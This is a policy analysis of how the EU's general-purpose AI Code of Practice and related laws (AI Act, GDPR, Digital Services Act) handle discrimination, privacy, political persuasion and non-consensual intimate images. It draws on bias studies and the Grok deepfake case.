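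Later research still finds the prejudice, but the effects are modest. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They took 260 pairs of statements in African American and Standard American English from an existing collection and used a language model to produce versions in two Nigerian varieties. They then asked the models about the speakers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, the models were about 17% more likely to give a negative adjective after a statement in African American English than after its Standard American English equivalent, and about 13% more likely after one in Nigerian Pidgin. All ten models showed the prejudice against African American English when asked about roommates, and nine did when asked about neighbours.

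As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. These also shifted the models' judgements, and the effect of dialect was only modestly larger. Some results look more like confusion than prejudice. Nigerian Pidgin, for instance, made the models more likely to describe a roommate as "loud" and also more likely to describe one as "quiet".

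The study measured word probabilities, not decisions about real tenants, and was not designed to test whether prejudice grows with capability. The models were most negative about the dialects whose text they predicted least well, so better understanding might reduce the prejudice, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues' finding on size suggests. But this pattern comes from comparing a handful of dialects, not stronger and weaker models.

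How a provider runs the test matters a good deal for recruitment, because a tool that ranks applicants compares them with one another. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) found more prejudice when models judged tweets in the two dialects together than separately. Further training to make a model treat both dialects alike reduced the average gap for some traits when it saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. A provider that tested applications one by one could therefore believe it had solved a problem that would reappear in a customer's ranking tool.

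A recruitment firm also cannot fix some of the causes, because they lie in data filters and reward models that only the model's developer can change. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research which found that developers' filters removed a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, leaving it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The reward models, which score answers during training, were also about 4% less accurate, on average, for texts in the dialect.

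### Names on job applications

The trend is very different when researchers signal race through names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models applications for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each of the 24,024 pairs contained two applicants who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The models had to answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

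The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, or about 21 extra interviews per 1,000 applicants. That is more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among 108 large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

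So discrimination by name has not simply grown as models have improved. Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial training run. This is plausible, but they did not retrain any models to check, and they tested only one model from the earlier period. Most of the models from the leading commercial developers were smaller, cheaper versions, so the study provides less evidence about the strongest models.

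A small average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. The smallest Llama model in the study favoured Black names by 3 points overall, yet it gave the two applicants different answers in about 15% of pairs. Many people of both races would have lost an interview because of their name. As Gao and colleagues point out, a screening tool that favours either group fails to treat applicants equally.

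The results on names and dialect are compatible, because developers seem to have changed how their models respond to names, an obvious sign of race, while dialect, a less obvious one, still affects the models' judgements. But results also depend on how researchers set up the test, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes such effects as rivalling demographic bias. A regulator should therefore be wary when a provider reports only one reassuring audit.

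The evidence on lending is mainly about specialised software. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 research on credit markets which found that machine learning predicted more accurately but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from better predictions. Since lenders use such models for one purpose, this is a harm of the application and only weak evidence about general-purpose models.

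### Personal data

A model can memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to a stranger. This harm begins with the provider, because a company that builds on the model can filter its answers but can't remove the memorised data. If the company instead connects the model to its own customer database and the model reveals someone's address, the problem is in the application.

A provider can test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues the text word for word. Outsiders can rarely do this thoroughly without the training data. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that larger models in the same family reproduced more of their training text.

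That finding concerns older models and text of every kind, not just personal data. Providers have since trained models to refuse many requests for private information. A newer model may therefore reveal less personal data even if it has memorized more, and a provider would have to test both memorization and disclosure to know whether the risk had grown.

### What a standard test can measure

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that MLCommons built from the list of hazards cited in the joint letter. The test covers 12 hazards, including privacy, hate, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, MLCommons sends a system 1,000 confidential prompts written to elicit a harmful answer. Several AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample.

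The system receives one of five grades, overall and for each hazard. An "Excellent" system gives harmful answers to at most 0.1% of prompts. For the other grades, MLCommons compares the system with a reference based on two of the safest small open-weight systems. A system is "Very Good" if its rate of harmful answers is at most half the reference's, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference's.

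This shows that providers can test several of the disputed risks with the same standard method used for weapons. Most of the grades depend on how well other systems perform, so they do not settle what level of harm is acceptable. Errors by the AI judges can also leave it unclear which grade a system deserves.

Version 1.0 covers the risks on the third draft's second list very unevenly:

| Risk on the second list | Closest hazard in AILuminate | Important gap |
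|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Hate | Unequal decisions and stereotypes |
| Privacy and data protection | Privacy | How much personal data the model has memorised |
| Child sexual abuse material | Child sexual exploitation | Images |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Sex-related crimes | Images |
| Democratic processes | Election advice | Political slant and persuasion |
| Environment | None | The whole risk |

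The test's most important omission for the dispute is discrimination. MLCommons explains that the test uses single questions and answers, while assessing bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions. This is only partly convincing, since Gao and colleagues measured discrimination with single questions. But one answer rarely proves discrimination, because a model may have a good reason to reject an applicant. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the model's answers about many similar people.

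Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that testing prompts separately cannot detect patterns of this kind. They describe a pilot that compares the tone of answers to pairs of prompts differing only in gender. The pilot covered only stereotypes from English-speaking America, so a European provider could have used the method but would have needed different examples. A standard test for discrimination was therefore feasible but unfinished in early 2025.

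AILuminate also tests complete systems, some of which include the provider's safety filters. A good grade may therefore reflect a filter rather than the model, and could mislead a downstream company that uses the model without that filter.

Another pilot by the same group shows why harmful content doesn't simply rise or fall with capability. The researchers paired pictures with written questions, such as a photograph of bleach with "Should I drink this?" Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, and open systems up to 14%. Some open systems were "safe by accident" because they hadn't understood the question. A more capable model is better at both recognising harmful requests and fulfilling them, so much depends on how the provider has trained it.

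### What the International AI Safety Reports cover

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a full section on bias, and concluded that technical measures had brought substantial improvements but did not always work. Developers can balance the training data, change the training process or correct a model's outputs, but each method has limits. For example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to make its images more varied.

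The writers also found it unclear how to measure bias in general, or how to know when a developer has reduced it enough. This supports the chairs' reluctance to require risk tiers for discrimination. But the writers added that similar gaps exist for dual-use risks, such as help with weapons. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a poor reason to require one assessment and make the other conditional.

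The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. It still covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, all of which are also on the Code's compulsory list.

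Bengio led the report and also chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the resemblance is not surprising. The report gives the chairs some support, because a large group of experts found it useful to separate frontier risks from broader ones. But it explains this separation by the greater uncertainty about frontier risks and by the work of other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. It does not conclude that bias is a problem of applications rather than models, or that bias has stopped mattering in advanced models.

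The new edition also covers intimate images made without consent. It describes removing sexual content from training data as an increasingly effective way to make such images harder to produce. This is another measure that only the model's developer can take. It is particularly useful for open-weight models, because users can get around safeguards that a developer adds later.

### Political slant and persuasion

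A provider can measure a model's political slant before release by asking it about disputed issues. According to the 2025 edition, researchers have found progressive, centrist and conservative slants in different systems, and a system's position may change with the topic or the language of the question. The causes include training data, the opinions of the people who rate answers, and companies' content filters. The slant therefore arises largely in the model, but the differences between systems do not suggest that it grows steadily with capability.

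Evidence on how much a slant affects users is limited. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. That is a large shift after such brief contact, but a short experiment may not reliably predict the effects of months of ordinary use.

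The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites some evidence that biased systems can affect users' political opinions, and that people trust a system more when it shares their ideology. It calls for more research to determine the overall effect. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still thought more tests under realistic conditions were needed.

Many researchers have also tested AI that is meant to persuade. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 participants, in which conversations with AI moved opinions on policy issues by 12 points. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model.

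In several other experiments in the 2026 edition, AI was at least as persuasive as people without special expertise, and it could match experts at writing a fixed text. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points, and real covert propaganda moved it by 23 points. These studies generally measured how far people said they agreed with a statement, not how they voted. Of all the disputed harms, political persuasion has the clearest link to advanced capabilities.

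Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about the effects of AI persuasion outside experiments. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the content. Getting a message in front of voters often costs more than writing it, and voters also hear from the other side. To estimate the danger to an election, a provider therefore has to consider how many people use the model and who could use it to reach voters, as well as how persuasive it is in tests.

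The Code's compulsory list covers this danger only as harmful manipulation, and the third draft counted only targeted manipulation. Researchers usually distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from persuasion by honest argument, although they disagree about where to draw the line. A provider that tested only for hidden influence would miss open conversations that change people's opinions. Not all of these are harmful, since people also change their minds in legitimate debates, but a campaign could use the same persuasive ability to spread false claims in millions of personal conversations.

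A careful provider could deal with that by writing an election scenario under harmful manipulation, but some democratic harms would still not fit. A model that gives voters the wrong polling date, or has an unintended political slant, isn't targeting anyone, so its provider could complete the compulsory assessment without looking for either problem.

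## Whether other EU laws cover the risks left out

The chairs argued that other EU laws dealt better with the risks they had removed, but they didn't match each risk to a law. For instance, CDT could only presume that they meant the GDPR to cover privacy. The laws they named differ in whom they bind and what they require, and the most relevant one has changed a good deal since March 2025.

Article 55 of the AI Act makes companies look for harms before they happen, whereas some laws punish harms afterwards. Another law is a full substitute only if it requires someone who can correct the same harm to look for it before people suffer it.

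### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Recruitment software is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 9 requires its provider to run a risk management process that covers fundamental rights, and Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use a system) to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties look stronger than the third draft's for the tool that ranks applicants lower for writing in dialect, because nobody has to show that the bias is specific to advanced capabilities.

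But they bind the recruitment firm and its customers, not the company behind the model, and CDT found several ways the bias could fall outside them. Many products that contain a general-purpose model are not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not the screening of tenants by private landlords, so a letting agent could use the same model to compare prospective tenants without any of these duties. Article 27 covers only public bodies and some private ones, such as those that provide public services, score borrowers or price life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer would not have to do the assessment.

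CDT also argues that Article 9 would miss a bias that comes from the model. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the design of its system or by supplying technical information, and a recruitment firm cannot redesign another company's model. This reading is too narrow, because the firm can still make design choices, such as testing several models and picking the least biased or keeping free text out of the ranking. It can also supply technical information by warning employers about dialect. These measures would work around the bias, but the firm could not fix the model itself.

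CDT's argument about Article 10 is stronger, because the recruitment firm can examine its own data but never sees the texts from which the model learned its associations.

An employer might also paste applications into a general chatbot instead of using the recruitment firm. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must help it with documentation, information on known limitations and technical access. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could be enough to do that.

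### What the omnibus delayed and what it added

None of these duties applies yet. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's June 2026 press release *AI Act*. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for recruitment and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise these systems.

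The practical delay may be longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only after a significant change to its design. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a recruitment firm that starts selling a tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

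This considerably weakens the chairs' argument on discrimination. In March 2025, they could expect the high-risk rules to start a year after the duties for models. The gap is now 28 months, and longer for older products.

Some of the other changes partly answer CDT's complaint that the recruitment firm would be left without information. The amended Article 25 expressly includes companies that supply an AI model for a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, and regulators can fine them if they don't. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The amended article also starts to apply in December 2027.

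A new Article 4a of the AI Act makes it easier for model providers to test for discrimination. The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnicity, health or religion, which makes it risky for a company to use such data even to look for discrimination. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do so under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to model providers, and acknowledged in the recitals that harmful biases can arise in models too. Providers may use the protected data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The legislators could have used the article to require model providers to test for discrimination, but they specified that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

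The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission therefore cannot fill a gap in other laws by making the existing Code binding on everyone, and no one can now bring the kind of court challenge that such an act would have allowed.

### Data protection law

Of the four laws, the GDPR comes closest to regulating models. It applies to any organisation, whatever its size, that decides why and how to process personal data, including a company that trains a model on such data, even if it sells no product of its own. The company must have a legal basis for the processing, use no more personal data than necessary, and carry out an impact assessment beforehand if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

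How the GDPR applies after training is less clear. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national data protection authorities, said that authorities must judge case by case whether a finished model still contains personal data. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood that somebody could extract the data, directly from the model or by prompting it, is insignificant. The Board also expects a company that deploys another company's model to check, as far as appropriate, whether the developer trained it lawfully.

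The Board listed measures that could help make a model anonymous, but CDT points out that the list is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Each provider therefore initially decides which measures the law requires and which are only desirable. CDT wanted the Code to turn these measures into a common standard, which would have made the data protection authorities' work easier without duplicating it. This is a good suggestion, though a provider that wrongly calls its model anonymous already takes a legal risk, because an authority can ask for the evidence.

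The GDPR covers some of the disputed harms much better than others. It deals directly with a model that repeats a stranger's address. It does little about the dialect bias, because a model would still associate a dialect with laziness even if its developer removed all personal data from it. The GDPR also applies when an employer feeds job applications into the tool, and it restricts fully automated decisions, but those duties fall mainly on the employer. It does even less about political slant or a wrong polling date.

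### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Services Act is the only one of the four whose duties resemble the Code's. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users must assess their systemic risks, including those to elections and children, every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. They publish the results, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand".

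A model provider has these duties only if it also runs such a service. CDT stresses that a company whose model is built into thousands of other firms' products may have no platform. CDT also cites an early analysis, which found that the first risk reports from companies that do have platforms concentrated on what users post and neglected the design of the services, including their algorithms.

The gap may narrow as chatbots gain users. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council provided for AI systems that themselves "constitute" a very large platform or search engine, so they evidently expect the Commission to designate some. The provider of a designated chatbot would have to assess risks to fundamental rights, even those not specific to advanced capabilities. This duty would still not cover the recruitment tool, because it reaches its customers without a platform.

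Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can examine how well a company assessed a risk, not only whether it did so, but enforcement is slow. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the preliminary finding that Meta did not properly assess how severe or likely scam advertisements were on Facebook and Instagram, including advertisements with AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and published these findings on 3 December 2026. Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

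The Digital Markets Act does almost nothing to cover the risks left out of the Code, and it is hard to see why the chairs named it. It regulates how companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers treat competitors and customers in their core services, such as app stores and search. According to CDT, it does not require anyone to assess fundamental rights, and the EU's high-level group on the Act treats risks to those rights as something to discuss with other regulators.

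### The case for relying on other regulators

The best reply to CDT is that other regulators are better placed to handle these risks, even if some legal gaps remain. Data protection authorities and national equality bodies have spent years on privacy and discrimination, while the AI Office is new and short of staff. A regulator that examines the finished recruitment tool can also see things the model's provider cannot, such as who applies, in which languages, and whether a person reviews the ranking. This is a serious advantage, because the way a tool compares applicants can change the size of a dialect bias.

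Having two sets of rules for the same harm also has drawbacks. The company does the paperwork twice, and two authorities may reach different conclusions or punish the same conduct twice. To address this, the European Parliament and Council wrote in the omnibus that authorities should avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" and should take account of each other's fines.

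Specialised regulators can also get some help from the rules for models. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can ask the authority that supervises a high-risk system for any documentation it needs, and that authority can demand the documents from the company. The third draft, as published by the European Commission, also allowed the AI Office to request a model's documentation on behalf of a national authority investigating a high-risk system from a different provider than the model's.

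This argument is a convincing case for having somebody examine the finished product, but a weaker one for excusing the model's provider, who is the only one able to change the training. EU law also has ways of limiting duplicate work without dropping a duty. The omnibus, for example, lets a deployer reuse the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, and the chairs could have written something similar for model providers. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules partly because the national authorities were not ready, which also weakens the argument.

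### The Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would digitally undress real people in photos they posted. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the victims, and ordinary photos posted online were enough to create the images. The law professor Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors.

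The case is a fair test of the chairs' argument because the harm was on their second list, nobody disputed that it was serious, and xAI was subject to several of the laws they had named. X is a very large platform. Grok had been part of it since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The legal basis is Articles 34 and 35, which contain the duties to assess and mitigate risks (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026).

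X's annual risk assessments suggest that it had not. Vergnolle examined all three and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Where X discussed protecting minors, it wrote mostly about checking users' ages and keeping children off the service, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If she is right, the law covered the risk but X left it out, as critics feared providers would do under the Code.

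The Commission opened its case within weeks, but Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided on 3 December, more than ten months later. The only fine on X under this law, €120 million at the end of 2025, was for earlier infringements. The Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct them in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. French prosecutors also investigated the affair. By March, they suspected Elon Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle links to.

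The harm continued on a smaller scale after xAI announced technical restrictions in January. In June, the magazine *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Grok.com is xAI's own website and not part of X, so it is less certain that X's duties as a platform cover it.

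The Code played no visible part in this. xAI had signed its safety and security chapter, but sexual images are not among the four named risks, so xAI would have had to consider them only as a possible further risk. xAI may also have had to report the images to the AI Office as a serious incident because they violated people's fundamental rights, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

A longer compulsory list might not have prevented the scandal. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only seven months after the images spread. A chatbot can also pass requests for pictures to a separate image model, which may fall outside the most strictly regulated class. xAI's failure also went beyond not noticing a danger. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built".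 With a compulsory outside assessment, the danger would at least have been documented before release and reported to a regulator.

### The ban on systems that make sexual images

The European Parliament and Council responded with a new law banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Euronews (2026) reports that their negotiators agreed on 7 May to add the ban to the omnibus, and it took effect on 2 December 2026.

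A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The recitals' examples of such measures include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, so the ban affects how models are trained even though it formally applies to systems. A user breaks the ban by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

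The German digital rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had warned in April that a ban could make open-source developers liable for other people's misuse even if they had taken proper precautions. The requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards largely addresses that concern. The legislators also allowed testers to try to produce child abuse material to check a system's compliance, provided national law gives them a defence.

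For this harm, the ban is stricter than an assessment under the Code would have been, because the provider must prevent the outcome. The AI Office enforces the ban against any system whose provider also developed the model, and against systems built into very large platforms, so it has authority over Grok on both grounds. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the AI Office can use information from a Digital Services Act investigation under the AI Act only if the company agrees, so it may have to gather evidence about Grok again.

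The ban does not cover a realistic picture in which intimate parts remain hidden and there is no sexual activity, so a user could still have a system put a clothed colleague in a bikini. It also does not directly cover a developer that releases a model without a system around it, although anyone who builds an undressing app on that model is liable.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not vigorously enforced its existing rules. She is probably right about X, which already had a duty to assess Grok. But the Digital Services Act would not have covered a small company selling an undressing app, and the new ban does. The chairs' claim that other laws handle this risk better has therefore become largely true about 21 months after they made it, because of a law that did not exist then. There is no comparable new law on discrimination.

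### Which harms the laws cover today

In the table below, "covered" means that a law already in force requires somebody to prevent the harm or look for it in advance, and "partly" means that the requirement applies only to some companies or some forms of the harm. Victims of any of these harms may have remedies afterwards, for example under anti-discrimination law. The table omits the Digital Markets Act because it does not require anyone to assess these harms.

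| Harm | AI Act rules for systems | GDPR | Digital Services Act | Main gap in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in recruitment | Not covered until December 2027 | Partly, through the employer's duties | Partly, on very large platforms | The model's provider need not test for it |
| Discrimination by private landlords | Not covered | Partly, through the landlord's duties | Partly, on very large platforms | No AI-specific duty on the tool or the model |
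| Leaks of memorised personal data | Not covered | Covered, unless the model is anonymous | Partly, on very large platforms | The provider makes the first judgment on anonymity |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Covered since 2 December 2026 | Partly, as misuse of personal data | Partly, on very large platforms | Pictures that hide intimate parts; models released alone |
| Child sexual abuse material | Covered since 2 December 2026 | Partly, if the child is identifiable | Partly, on very large platforms | Models released alone |
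| Election interference | Partly, through labels on deepfakes | Partly, if it uses voters' data | Partly, on very large platforms | Persuasion by chatbots outside those platforms |
| False information invented by a model | Not covered | Partly, if it concerns a real person | Partly, on very large platforms | Errors about anything else, such as polling dates |
| Unintended political slant | Not covered | Not covered | Partly, on very large platforms | Slant in models used elsewhere |

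## What the final Code changed

The final Safety and Security chapter came out on 10 July 2025, four months after the third draft. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) kept the four named risks but dropped the second list of risks "for potential consideration". Every signatory in the strictest class must now search for five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Apart from the four named risks, the signatory still decides which of the risks it finds are systemic.

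### Two routes into the assessment

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must fully assess any risk it has "identified" as systemic. It must treat the four named risks, which Appendix 1.4 calls "specified systemic risks", as identified whatever its model can do. The third draft had the same rule.

To identify any other systemic risks, the signatory first lists the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It then analyses their characteristics and sources, with the help of Appendices 1.2 and 1.3, and decides which of them are systemic. It must base the list on the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to the interests mentioned in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, also treats identifying these other risks as a duty.

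The third draft was looser because providers had to consult its second list only "as appropriate". The joint letter published by CDT criticized this list for not showing companies where to start investigating, which Appendix 1.1 of the final Code now does.

Measure 2.1 also requires providers to consider relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel when they write the list. If the AI Office published a warning about dialect bias in recruitment, for example, signatories would have to take it into account. They must also consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, so a company with a comparable image-generating model should consider the Grok affair.

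The final Code also added public mental health and concentration of power to its examples of risks, and changed "freedom of expression" to "freedom of expression and information". In the list of sources of risk, the chairs expanded the entry on "hallucination" to cover producing misinformation and obscuring where information comes from. This partly addresses Reporters Without Borders' complaint about the right to information, but falls short of the concrete safeguards the group wanted.

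Signatories "will draw upon" these examples. This wording is firmer than the third draft's, but it does not clearly require them to put every example on the list. A provider could leave one out if the harm could not come from its model, but it would struggle to justify leaving out discrimination if its model can rank job applicants.

### The test that a rights risk must still pass

Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential" characteristics of systemic risks and six "contributing" ones. The essential characteristics all come from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The contributing characteristics are that a risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, materialise quickly, cascade, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate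 harm.

The final Code is better suited to rights risks than the third draft in one respect. The draft's single list of attributes emphasised speed and irreversibility and left out reach. The final Code includes reach and makes clear that a slow harm, such as discrimination by many separate employers, can still be systemic.

But the condition that critics most wanted to remove is now the first essential characteristic, and a large number of users cannot substitute for it.

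The new division between essential and contributing characteristics also makes "specific" harder to interpret. A risk that "increases with model capabilities" has only a contributing characteristic, so a provider could argue that the essential condition must require more than that. It probably requires a significant increase. But it cannot require that only the most advanced models pose the risk, because the chairs based the four specified risks on the same appendices, and CBRN risks would not meet that requirement.

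The most useful change for the critics may be a new entry in Appendix 1.3, the list of risk sources, for "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The third draft had no such entry among its thirteen capabilities. The addition further weakens the argument that discriminatory bias, as a propensity, can never be specific to a capability.

However, the entry is less precise than those around it. A company can test offensive cyber capabilities by giving its model hacking tasks, but "capabilities that could cause infringement" describes a result rather than a skill. The company first has to work out which skills could lead to infringement, which might include recognising strangers in photographs or guessing someone's religion from their messages. The words "persistent and serious" also exclude isolated or minor infringements. Even a capability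 that fits the entry may not create a systemic risk, because the Code treats everything in Appendix 1.3 only as a potential source of one.

### What follows once a provider identifies a rights risk

Once a provider identifies a rights risk as systemic, the final Code treats it almost like the four risks it specifies. Commitment 3 requires the same analysis for "each identified systemic risk", including scenarios, model evaluations, an estimate of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.

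Under Measure 3.2, the evaluations must be at least state-of-the-art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They can examine a model's effects as well as its capabilities. They must also match the conditions in which the company expects people to use the model, so if recruitment tools compare applicants with one another, a test for hiring bias should too. The evaluation team needs expertise in the risk itself, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

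WITNESS wanted studies of how people actually use models to be an integral part of the assessment. Measure 3.1 now mentions surveys, community consultations and research with vulnerable groups, but only as examples of how a provider might gather information.

The critics made an unexpected gain in Measure 4.1. The third draft had made risk tiers optional for any risk beyond the four named ones. The final Code makes them the default for every identified risk, and a provider may use other criteria only if the risk is outside the four and tiers do not suit it.

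This may make little difference to discrimination in practice. A provider must define tiers by capabilities and can add propensities or other measures only as a supplement. A gap in how a model ranks two dialects is a propensity, so a provider could reasonably argue that tiers do not suit this kind of risk.

The chairs also weakened the requirements for tiers for all risks, including the four. In the third draft, at least one tier had to mark the point at which a risk became unacceptable, which CDT valued as a red line. The final Code requires only that at least one tier be above the level the model has reached. A provider must still explain how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and must not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it no longer has to use a tier to mark where a risk becomes unacceptable.

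The table compares the position of a rights risk in the two texts.

| Step | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for rights risks | Second list consulted "as appropriate" | Compulsory search based on five types of risk |
| Condition for a full assessment | Foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Three essential characteristics, including specificity |
| Risk tiers | Provider's choice | Required unless unsuitable |
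| A tier marked as unacceptable | Provider's choice | Not required for any risk |
| Quantitative indicators | Provider's choice | No separate requirement for any risk |
| Forecasts of when a model will reach a higher tier | Only for tiers based on capabilities | Required if the provider sets tiers |
| External evaluation before release | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Account of risks left out | Explanation of the selection in the model report | Description of the process in the model report |

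### What the AI Office and outsiders would see

A provider must give the AI Office its model report by the time it releases the model. If the provider has identified a risk to rights, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 require the report to include a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, all relevant evaluation results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must generally update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

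The report can contain much less about a risk that the provider has rejected. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it looked for risks of the five types, but not to explain why it dismissed any particular risk. The AI Office can ask for more, because Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep track of the key decisions in its assessment. The Office can also allow a provider acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report that the provider sends in the meantime need not describe the search, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office learns how its provider considered the risk of discrimination.

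The public will learn less than the AI Office because providers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The transparency chapter gives downstream companies a separate right to information. According to Zacherl's online edition, a recruitment firm, for example, can request what it needs to understand a model's limitations, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. Trade secrets remain protected, and the chapter does not require the provider to run a new bias test to answer.

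The final text does little to address the critics' worry that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen. Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk", meaning a risk the provider has identified. The final text also drops the third draft's commitment to "exploratory" outside assessments after release. Measure 3.5 instead gives evaluators free access to a model to study its identified risks. They might still find other risks, and the Code forbids a provider from retaliating against them or, in most cases, delaying publication by more than 30 business days.

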